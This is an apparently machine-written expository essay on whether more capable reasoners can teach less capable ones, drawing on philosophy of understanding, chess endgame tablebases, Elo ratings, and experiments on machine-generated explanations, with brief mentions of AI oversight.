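# Can stronger reasoners teach weaker ones what they know? Evidence from experts, engines and models

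## What it means to teach across a capability gap

A capability gap is a measured difference in performance between two reasoners on the same kind of task, such as the gap between a chess grandmaster and a club player, or between a large language model and a small one. Teaching across a modest gap is routine, but many people assume that a reasoner cannot explain what it knows to a much less capable one. People cannot teach calculus to dogs, and on this assumption machines may one day have roughly the same difficulty teaching people.

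Some recent papers on artificial intelligence (AI) bluntly claim that people could not understand a vastly more capable system. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which asks whether such a system could hold authority over people legitimately, calls incomprehensibility "the expected case rather than a worst-case possibility". It argues that the system owes its advantage to mental operations that humans cannot perform, and would lose that advantage if it had to think only in steps that humans can follow. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) goes further and presents the barrier as physical law. It argues that people can check that a superior system succeeds but can never know why.

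The question already matters in practice. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes institutions beginning to delegate judgment, in areas such as financial risk and critical infrastructure, to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine. People who cannot follow a system's reasons must supervise it some other way, for instance by checking its results or limiting what it can do. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) observes that the common advice to supervise, constrain and audit AI agents fails to separate work that requires the supervisor to understand what the agent did from work that requires only a yes or a no. If the assumption about wide gaps is true, people will eventually become unable to do the work that requires understanding.

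### Doing, recognising and accepting

"A explained it to B" can describe several different results. One is transfer, in which the weaker party, after being taught, solves new problems of the kind it failed before. For example, an apprentice mechanic learns from an older colleague how engines work, and the next week she finds the fault in an engine of a make she has never seen. A learner's teachability is how much the learner improves on new problems after a given amount of teaching.

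A crossword solver who gives up on a clue and looks up the answer sees at once that the word fits both the definition and the crossing letters. He can recognise a right answer that he could not find, but the next clue will be no easier for him. A traveller who hears from a guard that the next train leaves at 4:15 simply accepts the answer. There is nothing wrong with that, since people get most of their information this way, but the traveller will be right only as often as the guard is.

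Philosophers have addressed much of this question in their work on knowledge and understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports a common view that people who understand something can apply it to new cases and draw new inferences from it, as a mechanic does with an unfamiliar engine. Alison Hills calls this ability "cognitive control". Someone may believe, because a friend said so, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. *On Understanding and Testimony* (Malfatti, 2019) describes the standard position that telling people things easily gives them knowledge but little or no understanding. Similarly, someone who hears a perfect description of backstroke and believes every word still has to practise in the water.

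That position applies to teachers and students of every level, so if it is right, explanation is difficult even between equals. Boyd (2015), however, argues in *Testifying Understanding* that telling can convey understanding whenever the matter is easy for the listener, and a complex matter may be easy for an expert. Stephen Grimm makes a similar point with the example of a man who arrives late and says "traffic". His friend understands immediately because she already knows everything else she needs to. On this view, a wide gap is an obstacle mainly because the listener is likely to lack the background that would make a short explanation enough.

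B's opinion is not enough to tell which result a lesson has produced. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that the feeling of understanding and actual understanding can each occur without the other. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift when they do not.

In experiments too, people can become more willing to accept answers without getting better at recognizing correct ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several aids for people who had to judge whether an AI system's answers were correct. An explanation written by a language model led them to accept the answers more often. On more complex answers, such as lists and summaries, they were less accurate in the raw figures than when they had a PDF to consult. Accepting more answers is therefore poor evidence of better judgment. A test of recognition has to include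 wrong answers, because otherwise a judge who accepts everything would get a perfect score.

Language models cannot always verify an answer more reliably than they can produce one, although many methods for improving them assume they can. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that the advantage in verifying facts was robust only within a certain range of exposure to those facts during training. It also cites earlier work on other tasks in which models produced answers better than they verified them. A good score on one ability therefore doesn't show that a model is good at the other.

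### Gaps in information, skill and speed

A stronger reasoner may be ahead of a weaker one in information, in skill, or in speed and memory, and each gap calls for a different remedy. A doctor who has read a patient's blood results has information the patient lacks, and may be able to pass it on in a sentence. A doctor who can pick out the worrying results from a hundred has a skill, which takes instruction and practice to acquire. A computer that compares the results with ten million others in a second has an advantage in speed and memory. Teaching can't give the patient that advantage, although paper, a calculator or more time can make up for some of it.

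Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction for machines that outperform people in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They write that superhuman ability may come from sheer computing power, from a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, or from knowledge that humans do not have. They accept that computing power cannot be passed on to humans, but add that a machine may use it to find ideas that people can then learn.

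Real gaps usually combine differences in knowledge with differences in raw capacity, such as speed or memory. Early chess engines drew on human chess knowledge but owed their superhuman strength to the number of variations they could examine. Human masters appear to have better memories than amateurs, but Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, attribute this advantage largely to familiarity with tens of thousands of meaningful arrangements of pieces, learned through experience. A student might learn every idea a chess engine could teach and still lose every game to it, because the engine would still calculate faster. Teaching can therefore succeed even when most of the gap remains.

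### Measuring the size of a gap

Where two reasoners attempt the same problems, the simplest measure is the share that each one solves. For contests, the best-known scale is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. A player's expected score in a game is the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. For a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's, the usual formula is:

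expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5 each. For d = 75, the power of ten is about 0.65 and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.65, or about 0.61, which means about 61 points from a hundred games. For d = 400, the power of ten is exactly 0.1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Each additional 400 rating points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so at d = 800 the stronger player should score about 0.99.

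These figures are approximations. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table that departs slightly from the formula and gives 0.60 for a difference of 75 points and 0.92 for 400. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that in actual play, the stronger players scored 88.2% in the 836 games in which the difference was exactly 400. Above a difference of 735 points, FIDE's table gives the stronger player 1.00, so games between very unequal players provide almost no information about the size of the gap, which has to be estimated through opponents of intermediate strength.

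*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) applies this method to AI, using Elo differences to express how far a system is ahead of the weaker overseer meant to supervise it. But a rating difference gives only the size of a gap, not its cause. Two players may each be 400 points behind a third, one because they don't know opening theory they could learn from a book, and the other because they calculate slowly.

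### Testing whether a lesson worked

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that a machine's explanations should enable people to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. This standard has a precedent in the work of the computer scientist Donald Michie, who sorted learning programs into three grades. A "weak" learner only improves its own predictions, a "strong" one also states what it has learned in symbols, and an "ultra-strong" one teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than they would have by studying the data alone.

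Researchers can check for such an improvement with a fairly standard experiment. They randomly assign learners to a lesson group or a control group and give everyone a pre-test. The lesson group then has the lesson, while the control group spends the same time practising on similar material. Afterwards, everyone takes a post-test, without help, on held-out problems, which they didn't see during the teaching.

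The pre-test checks whether the learners could already do the task and whether one group was better from the start. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in the first of the three randomised trials (1,222 participants in total) in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. Some people worked through twelve fraction problems with an AI assistant that could supply the answers, and others worked without it. Both groups then did three more problems alone. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of them, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and a weak participant with the assistant could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second trial they based exclusions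 on an unaided pre-test instead, and the two groups lost similar proportions. The AI group still did worse, solving 71% against the control group's 77%, but the gap had shrunk from 17 percentage points to 6.

The same trials show why learners need to take the post-test without help. While the assistant was available, its users outperformed the control group. Most of them (61% in the second trial) said they had used it mainly to get direct answers, and this subgroup later solved only 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference does not prove that asking for hints protects learning, but it is consistent with the distinction between accepting answers and becoming able to find them.

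Held-out problems guard against memorised answers. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews evidence that people score higher on tests of mental ability when they take the test again. The average gain is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations if the questions are identical and 0.22 to 0.23 if they are new. But when the new questions differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical ones. Held-out problems therefore need to differ from the practised ones in more than names and numbers.

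Test problems can also be too remote from what was taught. Sala and Gobet found that training children's working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a short time, improved their performance on other memory tasks by nearly half a standard deviation but had almost no effect on school subjects or general reasoning. A fair test of a chess lesson uses unfamiliar chess positions, and failure to improve at algebra would not count against the lesson.

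The control group helps separate the effect of teaching from the effect of practice, which can be just as large. In Sommer and Arendasy's review, practice on sample questions raised test scores by 0.22 to 0.40 standard deviations, and coaching by an instructor, which normally includes practice, raised them by 0.33 to 0.64. These ranges overlap, so if a class improves by 0.35 after a lesson, the whole gain may come from practice. What the control group does also matters, because novelty and the expectation of improvement can raise scores too. Sala and Gobet report that music lessons appeared to improve children's cognitive and school performance by 0.25 standard deviations compared with groups that did nothing special, but by only 0.03 compared with groups that did some other activity.

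*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a trial that compared machine-written explanations with self-study. A program had learned a strategy for choosing the most informative test to perform next, for example when searching a list. One group of participants studied alone, a second read explanations of the strategy generated by a language model, and a third read explanations that human experts had written from the same learned programs. The second group did no better than the first. The third did better than both, although the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If this result holds up, the participants could learn the strategy, and the problem was how the machine explained it. Without the self-study group, the researchers could not have told whether the machine's explanations had taught anything.

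Few studies of people working with AI come close to this design. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 74 experiments on joint human and AI performance. Only 10 included conditions in which participants found out whether their answers were right, and the typical experiment was a single session without practice trials. Such experiments measure how well people do with the machine's advice, but not what they could do without it. The AlphaZero study by Schut and colleagues did test four grandmasters on unseen puzzles before and after a lesson, but it describes no control group.

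### The main views

Those who hold the strictest version of the assumption believe that some knowledge cannot be explained, even in principle, because no chain of steps short enough for B to follow leads to what A knows. Others think the form of the knowledge matters more than the size of the gap, because a compact rule may be teachable across a huge gap, while a knack that rests on thousands of cases may be hard to teach even to a near equal.

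Others think B can judge an answer that it could never have worked out, and they have proposed procedures such as debate, in which two strong models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Some researchers attribute much of the difficulty to the teacher. People who know a subject well tend to misjudge what others know or find hard, a tendency called the curse of knowledge. On this view, an explanation may fail more because of how A teaches than because of what B could learn.

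## Whether some knowledge is beyond explanation in principle

Philosophers and scientists have given several reasons to think that some knowledge cannot be taught by explanation, however good the teacher. The person who has it may be unable to put it into words, the listener may be unable to form the concepts, or a full explanation may be too long for anyone to follow. The physicist David Deutsch rejects all such limits and argues that people can understand anything that any mind could understand.

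### Knowledge that its holder cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and much skilled work depends on it, including sorting day-old chicks by sex.

His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve brings the bicycle upright again. A bicycle that leans at an angle θ and moves at speed v balances on a curve of radius

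r = v² / (g tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres at 5 metres per second and about 117 metres at twice that speed. Cyclists obey this rule without knowing it. Learning the formula would not help them, because they have no time to apply it and it leaves out most of what a rider does.

Polanyi thought that apprentices can still acquire such skills by watching and imitating a master, and that they even pick up rules the master follows unknowingly. His limit therefore applies only to explaining a skill. It also has little to do with the gap in reasoning ability between teacher and learner, since a cyclist cannot explain balance even to an equally clever friend.

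Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to build programs from experts' knowledge. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that experts are confident they can state the rules they use, but are usually wrong. In their experience, the more complex a mental skill is, the more of it the expert cannot access. They add that experts teach apprentices mainly through a carefully ordered series of examples.

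### Concepts that a mind cannot form

The philosopher Colin McGinn proposed a stricter limit in the 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* He calls a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce a concept of that thing. Monkeys can grasp some things that rats cannot, and McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be the first without such limits.

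McGinn's main example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain gives rise to conscious experience, and asks how people could form a concept of it. Introspection acquaints us with our experiences but not with the brain, and the senses acquaint us with the brain only as matter arranged in space. Scientists introduce concepts of things they can't perceive to explain what they observe, but McGinn argues that these will always be concepts of more matter in space. If so, neither introspection nor the study of the brain can give us a concept of the property that connects the brain to experience, though another kind of mind might find the connection simple.

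On this view, a being that understood consciousness could not teach it to people, however short its theory was or however long they studied it. But McGinn's argument assumes that people can form concepts only in these ways, which is hard to establish in advance. Physicists now use concepts, such as the quantum state, that bear little resemblance to anything people perceive. The philosopher Daniel Dennett also objected to the comparison with animals, because a monkey that cannot understand the answer to a question about electrons cannot understand the question either, whereas people do seem to understand the question about consciousness.

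### Explanations too long to follow

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes two claims about the limits of explaining AI. "Unexplainability" means that some decisions of an advanced system have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. "Incomprehensibility" means that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

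One of his examples is a neural network that decides on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. If a bank discloses all the facts and the network's weights, it has handed over a copy of the network, which doesn't help anyone understand the decision. If the bank names only the one or two most important facts, the applicant can follow the explanation, but it is no longer accurate, because the other facts also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

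To show that the problem is general, Yampolskiy compares explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a message without losing any information. No method can shorten every message. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string), so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter string. In general, there are 2^N strings of N digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones. Fewer than one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten or more digits.

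This counting argument is correct, but it covers all possible strings, almost all of which have no pattern. Ordinary text compresses well because it has patterns, and a network can learn to judge loans only if repayment has patterns too. The argument therefore does not show that any particular useful decision lacks a short explanation. Yampolskiy replies that a system could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but would then sometimes miss the best one. This reply assumes that the best decisions are often incompressible, which is the point in dispute.

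Yampolskiy's argument also depends heavily on requiring complete accuracy. An explanation that enabled a loan officer to predict 95 of the next 100 decisions would fail this standard, although the officer would have learned a great deal. An explanation can also be accurate without being complete. For example, "We would have approved the loan if you had earned £3,000 more" may be exactly true, and an applicant can easily understand it.

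Yampolskiy bases his case for incomprehensibility mainly on differences in intelligence. Adults explaining something difficult to a small child often oversimplify or make up a story, such as that storks bring babies, and the child accepts the answer without understanding. He expects the gap between a superintelligent system and the cleverest adult to be at least as wide. He suggests that a concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other and do not measure how difficult concepts are. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, far beyond the range in which anyone can calibrate a test.

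Yampolskiy also cites Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has true statements that cannot be proved within it. He argues that if explanations are proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But in those cases the AI has no proof either, so the theorem does not show that a stronger reasoner has an explanation that a weaker one cannot follow.

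For Yampolskiy, a perfect explanation is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a player could check those moves without knowing how the program found them. He worries that some proofs will be far too long for anyone to check, as some chess proofs already are.

### Chess endings that computers have solved

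An endgame tablebase is a complete list of the positions that can arise with a given set of pieces, together with the result of each under perfect play. Computers build it backwards from checkmate. To find White's wins, a program first lists every position in which Black is checkmated. It then finds the positions in which White, to move, can reach one of those, and marks them as mate in one. Next it finds the positions in which Black is to move and every legal move leads to a mate in one, then those in which White can reach one of these, and so on until it finds no new positions. The program finds Black's wins in the same way, and the remaining positions are draws. If a capture or promotion changes the set of pieces, the program looks up the result in a table it has already completed.

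Unlike an ordinary chess program, which estimates the best move, a tablebase gives moves that are certain to be correct unless its software has errors. The only way Michie and Hayes-Michie knew to rule out such errors was to build a second database from scratch and compare the two. Hurd went further in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, producing a database with a computer-checked proof that its contents follow from the rules of chess.

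A king and queen against a king can form only about 40,000 positions, and White can almost always force mate within ten moves. Adding pieces soon produces much longer wins. In the table below, a win ends at checkmate, or at a capture or promotion that leaves a simpler winning position.

| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions | Longest known win, in moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 115 |
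| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 243 |
| 7 | 420 trillion | 517 |
| 8 | 38 quadrillion | 584 |

The physicist Marc Bourzutschky found the eight-piece record in a search of endings without pawns, described in ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022). The longest known win with seven pieces takes 549 moves, counted to checkmate. These figures do not account for the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

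Nobody has a complete eight-piece tablebase. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial one that Bourzutschky built with the programmer Niklas Fiekas. It covers only positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. The tables occupy 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes). They cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in actual games.

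### Experts who tried to learn from the tables

With the help of a tablebase, people have learned to play some smaller endings well. In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played with a queen against a computer that defended perfectly with a rook. He failed to win within fifty moves, studied the ending, and in a second attempt won the rook on the fiftieth move. The British endgame specialist John Roycroft mastered king and rook against king and knight, an ending nobody had fully understood before a computer solved it. When researchers tested him on winning positions in 1980, he played every move perfectly.

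Roycroft then chose a harder ending, two bishops against a knight. Since 1851 chess players had believed that the knight's side could usually draw by adopting a defensive formation that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had recommended. In 1983 a database by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops nearly always win, though they may need 66 moves to capture the knight. Michie and Roycroft wanted to know whether an expert could master an ending that seemed too complex for any unaided person. Roycroft first prepared with very little access to the database, then played against it. Later he had unlimited access and could look up all the best moves in any position and the number of moves to the win.

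The outcome was mixed. According to Michie and Hayes-Michie, Roycroft could not master the entire ending but achieved "at least partial mastery". He also managed to divide the winning process into five phases:

- White frees a trapped bishop or king.
- Black retreats over about 14 moves into the Kling and Horwitz formation.
- White takes about eight moves to force the black king out of it.
- More than 20 moves follow in which Black tries to set up the formation again.
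- White wins the knight in about 12 more moves.

Roycroft called the fourth of these phases "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and found it mysterious at times. The study shows that an expert can extract a partial strategy from a table of about 250 million positions. Its only learner was exceptional, so it cannot show what other players could have learned.

Michie and Hayes-Michie next turned to the endgame of a queen against two bishops, which they considered even less accessible. Roycroft sent 13 chess masters, four of them grandmasters, the moves of a 71-move win and asked them to describe any phases or principles they could find. Only three replied, all anonymously, and they disagreed. One saw no distinct phases, but noticed that the queen often moves suddenly to a distant square. Another divided the win into three stages, of 10, 33 and 28 moves, in which the queen drives the enemy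 pieces towards a corner.

The longest reply was also the most pessimistic. The master who wrote it recognised all the individual manoeuvres, such as pins and changes in the direction of attack, but saw no pattern that would help a player find them in the right order, and wrote that "quite possibly there is no such organized pattern". People would have to devise patterns, "real or imaginary", to teach the ending, according to the master, who still thought that players would benefit from knowing that the ending is generally winnable, because they would no longer settle for a draw.

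Three replies about one sequence of moves are weak evidence that no rule exists, and no one tested whether the three-stage plan helps a player win. Some learners may need surprisingly little help. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* tells how the young Peter Leko, later a challenger for the world championship, worked out a winning strategy for an endgame in his head overnight and played it flawlessly against a computer in the morning.

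### The case for universal explainers

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that no knowledge is permanently out of human reach. He starts from the result in computer science that a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the laws of physics allow such a machine to simulate any physical object, including a brain of any kind. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program step by step, so people are universal in this sense too. People could therefore run any program that a superior mind could. The superior mind would be ahead only in speed and memory, which people can extend with paper and computers.

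Deutsch also argues that people are "universal explainers", meaning that anything that can be explained at all can be explained to them. People improve their explanations by guessing and criticising their guesses, and he sees no natural point at which this process must stop. If some part of the world were beyond all human explanation, he argues, people would be no better placed than if it were under supernatural control.

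Calculus supports Deutsch's view. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz were among the most gifted mathematicians of their century, yet ordinary students now learn what they discovered. Newton and Leibniz had to work out which questions to ask and abandon many wrong ideas, whereas a teacher can go straight to the ideas that work. Deutsch still considers learning a creative act, because students have to guess what the teacher means and correct their guesses, but the teacher's words rule out most of the wrong guesses. Even Yampolskiy accepts that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, though he adds that both might take more than any human has.

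The example proves only that people can learn things they could never have discovered. Newton had a human brain, and mathematicians have spent three centuries simplifying his ideas and notation. Dogs cannot learn calculus however long they have, so differences between kinds of mind matter. Deutsch answers that people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, the ability to create explanations, and that there are no further thresholds. Someone who believes in limits can reply that people might be unable to recognize a further threshold, just as dogs cannot recognize the one people crossed.

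The argument is weakest where it moves from computation to explanation. A clerk who had never seen a chessboard could do all the arithmetic in a chess program by hand and produce excellent moves, but would learn nothing about chess. Being able to run every program is therefore different from understanding what every program does. Deutsch himself thinks that computers will need the right program before they can create explanations, so he needs a separate argument that human understanding has no limits. His comparison with the supernatural does not provide one, because McGinn's closed subjects follow natural laws that some other mind might understand.

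### Whether following every step is enough

A person can follow every step of an explanation without understanding the whole. The pessimistic chess master followed all 71 moves of the win and had computer results for the alternatives, but could not say how a player should find the right sequence. Someone in this position can recognise that a particular line wins but may not be able to produce the next move if the opponent plays differently. A complete explanation of the sort Yampolskiy describes would not be enough to transfer the knowledge, even if people had time to read it.

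An explanation does not always need to be complete. Deutsch points out that people can explain why water boils in a kettle without tracking its molecules, because the relations between heat, temperature and bubbles do not depend on most of the molecular detail. The same explanation works for any kettle. Roycroft's five phases are a chess equivalent, though a much less reliable one. Yampolskiy is right that a shorter account usually loses something, but the learner may not need what is lost to solve the problems they face.

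### What "given enough time" concedes

Yampolskiy and Deutsch agree more than their conclusions suggest. Yampolskiy allows that people might belong to the same theoretical class as superintelligent machines "given infinite time", but expects them to fail in practice. Deutsch places no limit on what people can understand, but accepts that they need time and memory. How close this brings him to Yampolskiy's view depends on how much of each they need.

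*Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* (Muggleton and Michie, 1996) lists estimates that a person can take in about 30 bits per second through a single channel and can have explicitly stored at most about 10 billion bits by the age of 50. Michie's copy of the table for two bishops against a knight held about 970 million bits. Reading it at that rate would take just over a year without sleep, and storing it would take about a tenth of the 10 billion bits. The partial eight-piece tables on Lichess hold about 550 trillion bits, which would take nearly 600,000 years to read and about 55,000 times that storage to hold.

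Deutsch's claim requires "enough" memory, and people don't have enough to play such endings perfectly unaided. Computers can make up for the lack, as he says, but a player who looks up each move is only accepting answers. His claim has practical value only if a shorter explanation exists that people can learn and apply themselves, and universality doesn't guarantee one.

### Whether a tablebase contains knowledge

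Each entry in a tablebase gives the result for one position and doesn't help with any other. Roycroft described the contents as "inert but absolute" knowledge. If a concept is defined as something that helps to solve a whole class of problems, a tablebase contains no concepts. It is therefore a poor example of a brilliant reasoner that cannot explain its ideas.

Some tables nevertheless have simple concepts behind them. Michie and Hayes-Michie considered every way of placing a white king, a white rook and a black king on the board, which gives 64³, or 262,144, arrangements. If White is to move, about a third of these are illegal because they meet at least one of three conditions: two pieces share a square, the kings are adjacent, or the black king is in check. Someone who knows these conditions can identify every illegal arrangement without the table.

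Cigol, a program by the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton, began to rediscover these conditions from examples. It received two positions that were illegal because the kings were diagonally adjacent. The user rejected its first proposed rule, which was too broad. Cigol then invented a relation that held between the numbers 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which the user named "adjacent". Michie and Hayes-Michie deliberately began with this easy case, but they hoped that such programs would eventually find concepts in chess endings too hard for human experts and teach those concepts to people.

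The harder tables also have a short description, which consists of the rules of chess and the procedure for working backwards from mate. A patient beginner can understand both in an afternoon, and so understand why every move in the tables is correct. This weakens Yampolskiy's comparison with incompressible strings, because a few pages of instructions are enough to regenerate trillions of entries. But carrying out those instructions takes an enormous amount of calculation. A player needs a rule that is both short and quick to apply, and for the longest wins nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

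### What each view predicts

Yampolskiy's view implies that for some decisions of advanced systems, people will never have a completely accurate explanation that they can follow. Deutsch's view implies that someone can eventually find an adequate explanation for every decision that has one, and that people can learn it. A single lesson would not refute either view. If it failed, a better explanation might appear later, and if it succeeded, Yampolskiy could still be right about other decisions.

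McGinn and Deutsch disagree more directly. If McGinn is right, extra time, notes, computers or a superior teacher will bring people no closer to understanding how the brain produces consciousness. Deutsch predicts that people with such help can solve the problem. A short, accurate theory would remove the obstacle Yampolskiy describes, but not McGinn's.

Polanyi's view is the easiest to test. If he is right, learners who only hear the rules of a skill will do worse on new problems than learners who practise under a master, even if the master is only slightly better than they are. Deutsch can accept that result, but he would say that the master's knowledge could one day be put into words.

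Researchers could at least use tablebases to measure how much a short explanation conveys. They could teach one group of players the three-stage plan for a queen against two bishops, give another group the same amount of practice without it, and then have both groups play unfamiliar winning positions against the tablebase. Because the tablebase gives the correct result for every position, they could count how often each group threw away a win.

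## The view that teachability depends on the form of the knowledge

A number theorist can teach a ten-year-old in a minute that a number is divisible by three if its digits add up to a multiple of three. But even a brilliant teacher can teach the same child a page of a telephone directory only entry by entry. Examples like these suggest that teachability depends less on the gap between teacher and learner than on the form of the knowledge. On this view, a lesson succeeds if the rule is short, easy to apply, and stated in terms the learner already understands.

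Some researchers have tested the view by teaching people rules that computer programs had learned. Others have worked out mathematically how few examples a perfect teacher would need.

### Michie's criterion

Michie proposed three grades of machine learning in 1988, and only the ultra-strong grade requires people to learn from the machine and outperform those who study the data alone. A program can reach the strong grade by stating its rules in symbols, even if nobody learns anything from them. Some early programs learned to classify chess endgame positions by the number of moves to a win, and expressed the results as decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple questions. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) reports that chess experts had difficulty understanding these trees because they were so complex.

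Ai and colleagues turn Michie's comparison into a number, the explanatory effect:

E = C(explained) − C(unaided)

C(explained) is the average accuracy on new cases among people who have briefly studied an explanation of the machine's rule. C(unaided) is the same average among people who have studied only the examples. An explanation is beneficial if E is above zero and harmful if E is below zero.

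Michie's criterion does not require the machine to be far ahead of its students, so a program can meet it by teaching something very easy. A rise in the students' performance also does not prove that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes how the machine reached its result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* treats faithfulness as a separate requirement.

### A rule that students could use but not find

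The first program to meet the criterion in an experiment was Metagol, which learns logical rules from examples. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues, reports the experiment. The 2025 trial of model-written explanations has the same main title. The participants in the 2018 experiment were 43 cognitive science students who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. They read a list of facts from an invented branch of chemistry, with examples of what did and did not count as "exothermic". The concept had the same logical structure as the relation between grandparent and grandchild.

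The researchers asked 22 of the students to work out the rule themselves. Thirteen attempted an answer, and only one got it right. The other 21 then averaged 1.76 correct answers out of 7 on questions that required the rule. After seeing Metagol's version, they averaged 5.24 on a similar set. A second group of 21 did an unrelated task instead, then saw Metagol's rule and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. This group had not taken the test before, so practice cannot explain why it scored so much higher than 1.76.

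The students could therefore apply a rule that almost none of them could find. But they were unusually well prepared, because they could read the notation and had known the concept of a grandparent since childhood, though under another name.

The same paper describes an experiment that separates the length of a rule from the difficulty of using it. Seventy-eight students answered questions about family relations defined in Prolog. A definition of "great-grandparent" that uses only "mother" and "father" takes eight lines, one for each possible chain of three parents. Defining "parent" first reduces the total to three. "Ancestor" takes four lines either way, but its definition is recursive. An ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so the reader may have to apply the definition repeatedly. The students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on great-grandparents and 4.2 on ancestors.

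All the participants answered the ancestor questions last, so tiredness may account for part of the difference. The number of lines in a rule also appears to be a poor guide to how hard the rule is to use. Shortening the great-grandparent definition appeared to help only in the hardest version of the task, where the relations had meaningless names, and even there the effect was not statistically significant.

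### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window". This means the rule must be small enough for the learner to take in, and applying it must be less work than solving the problem without it.

For the limit on size, they treat the learner as someone searching through possible rules. Suppose that a rule consists of n clauses, that each clause follows one of m templates, and that it has up to j conditions built from p basic ideas. The number of possible rules is then

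mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

In the game Ai and colleagues studied, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 4 × 2³, or 32. A rule with four clauses is one of about a million, and a rule with seven is one of about 34 billion. People can hardly consider a million rules one by one, so the figure is best read as a rough measure of how much a learner has to keep track of. Ai and colleagues expect explanations to do harm when this figure passes some limit, which differs between groups of people.

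They measure work by counting the symbols a person would handle when applying the rule step by step. A noughts-and-crosses position counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each square. Finding one legal move takes 34: 12 for the question, 21 for the statement that one position leads to another, and 1 for the answer. They compare the total for the machine's rule with that for a method that uses the least possible background knowledge, in this case only the legal moves and what a win looks like. If the machine's rule takes at least as many symbols, they expect no benefit.

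A well-chosen concept can considerably reduce the work of solving a problem. In noughts and crosses, a "pair" is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To find a win in two moves, a player who lacks this concept has to examine each move, every reply and every move after that. A player who has it can look for a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins by completing the other.

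### When explanations helped and when they did harm

Ai and colleagues first tried their explanations on ordinary noughts and crosses, with British undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. They thought the adults already knew the game too well and the explanations overwhelmed the children. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. The two games have the same structure, but players can't see the lines in the Island Game.

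The researchers selected 58 of 90 online participants, all with middling scores on a pre-test, and randomly divided them into two groups of 29. Everyone learned what a pair was, practised on nine positions and found out which moves were right. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. The post-test used rotated and reflected versions of the 15 pre-test positions, five for each length of win.

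| Moves needed to win | The program's rule | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One | Complete a line | No clear effect |
| Two | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Higher scores than self-study (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Make exactly one pair, so that once the opponent has blocked it you can win in two | Scores fell (p = 0.005) |

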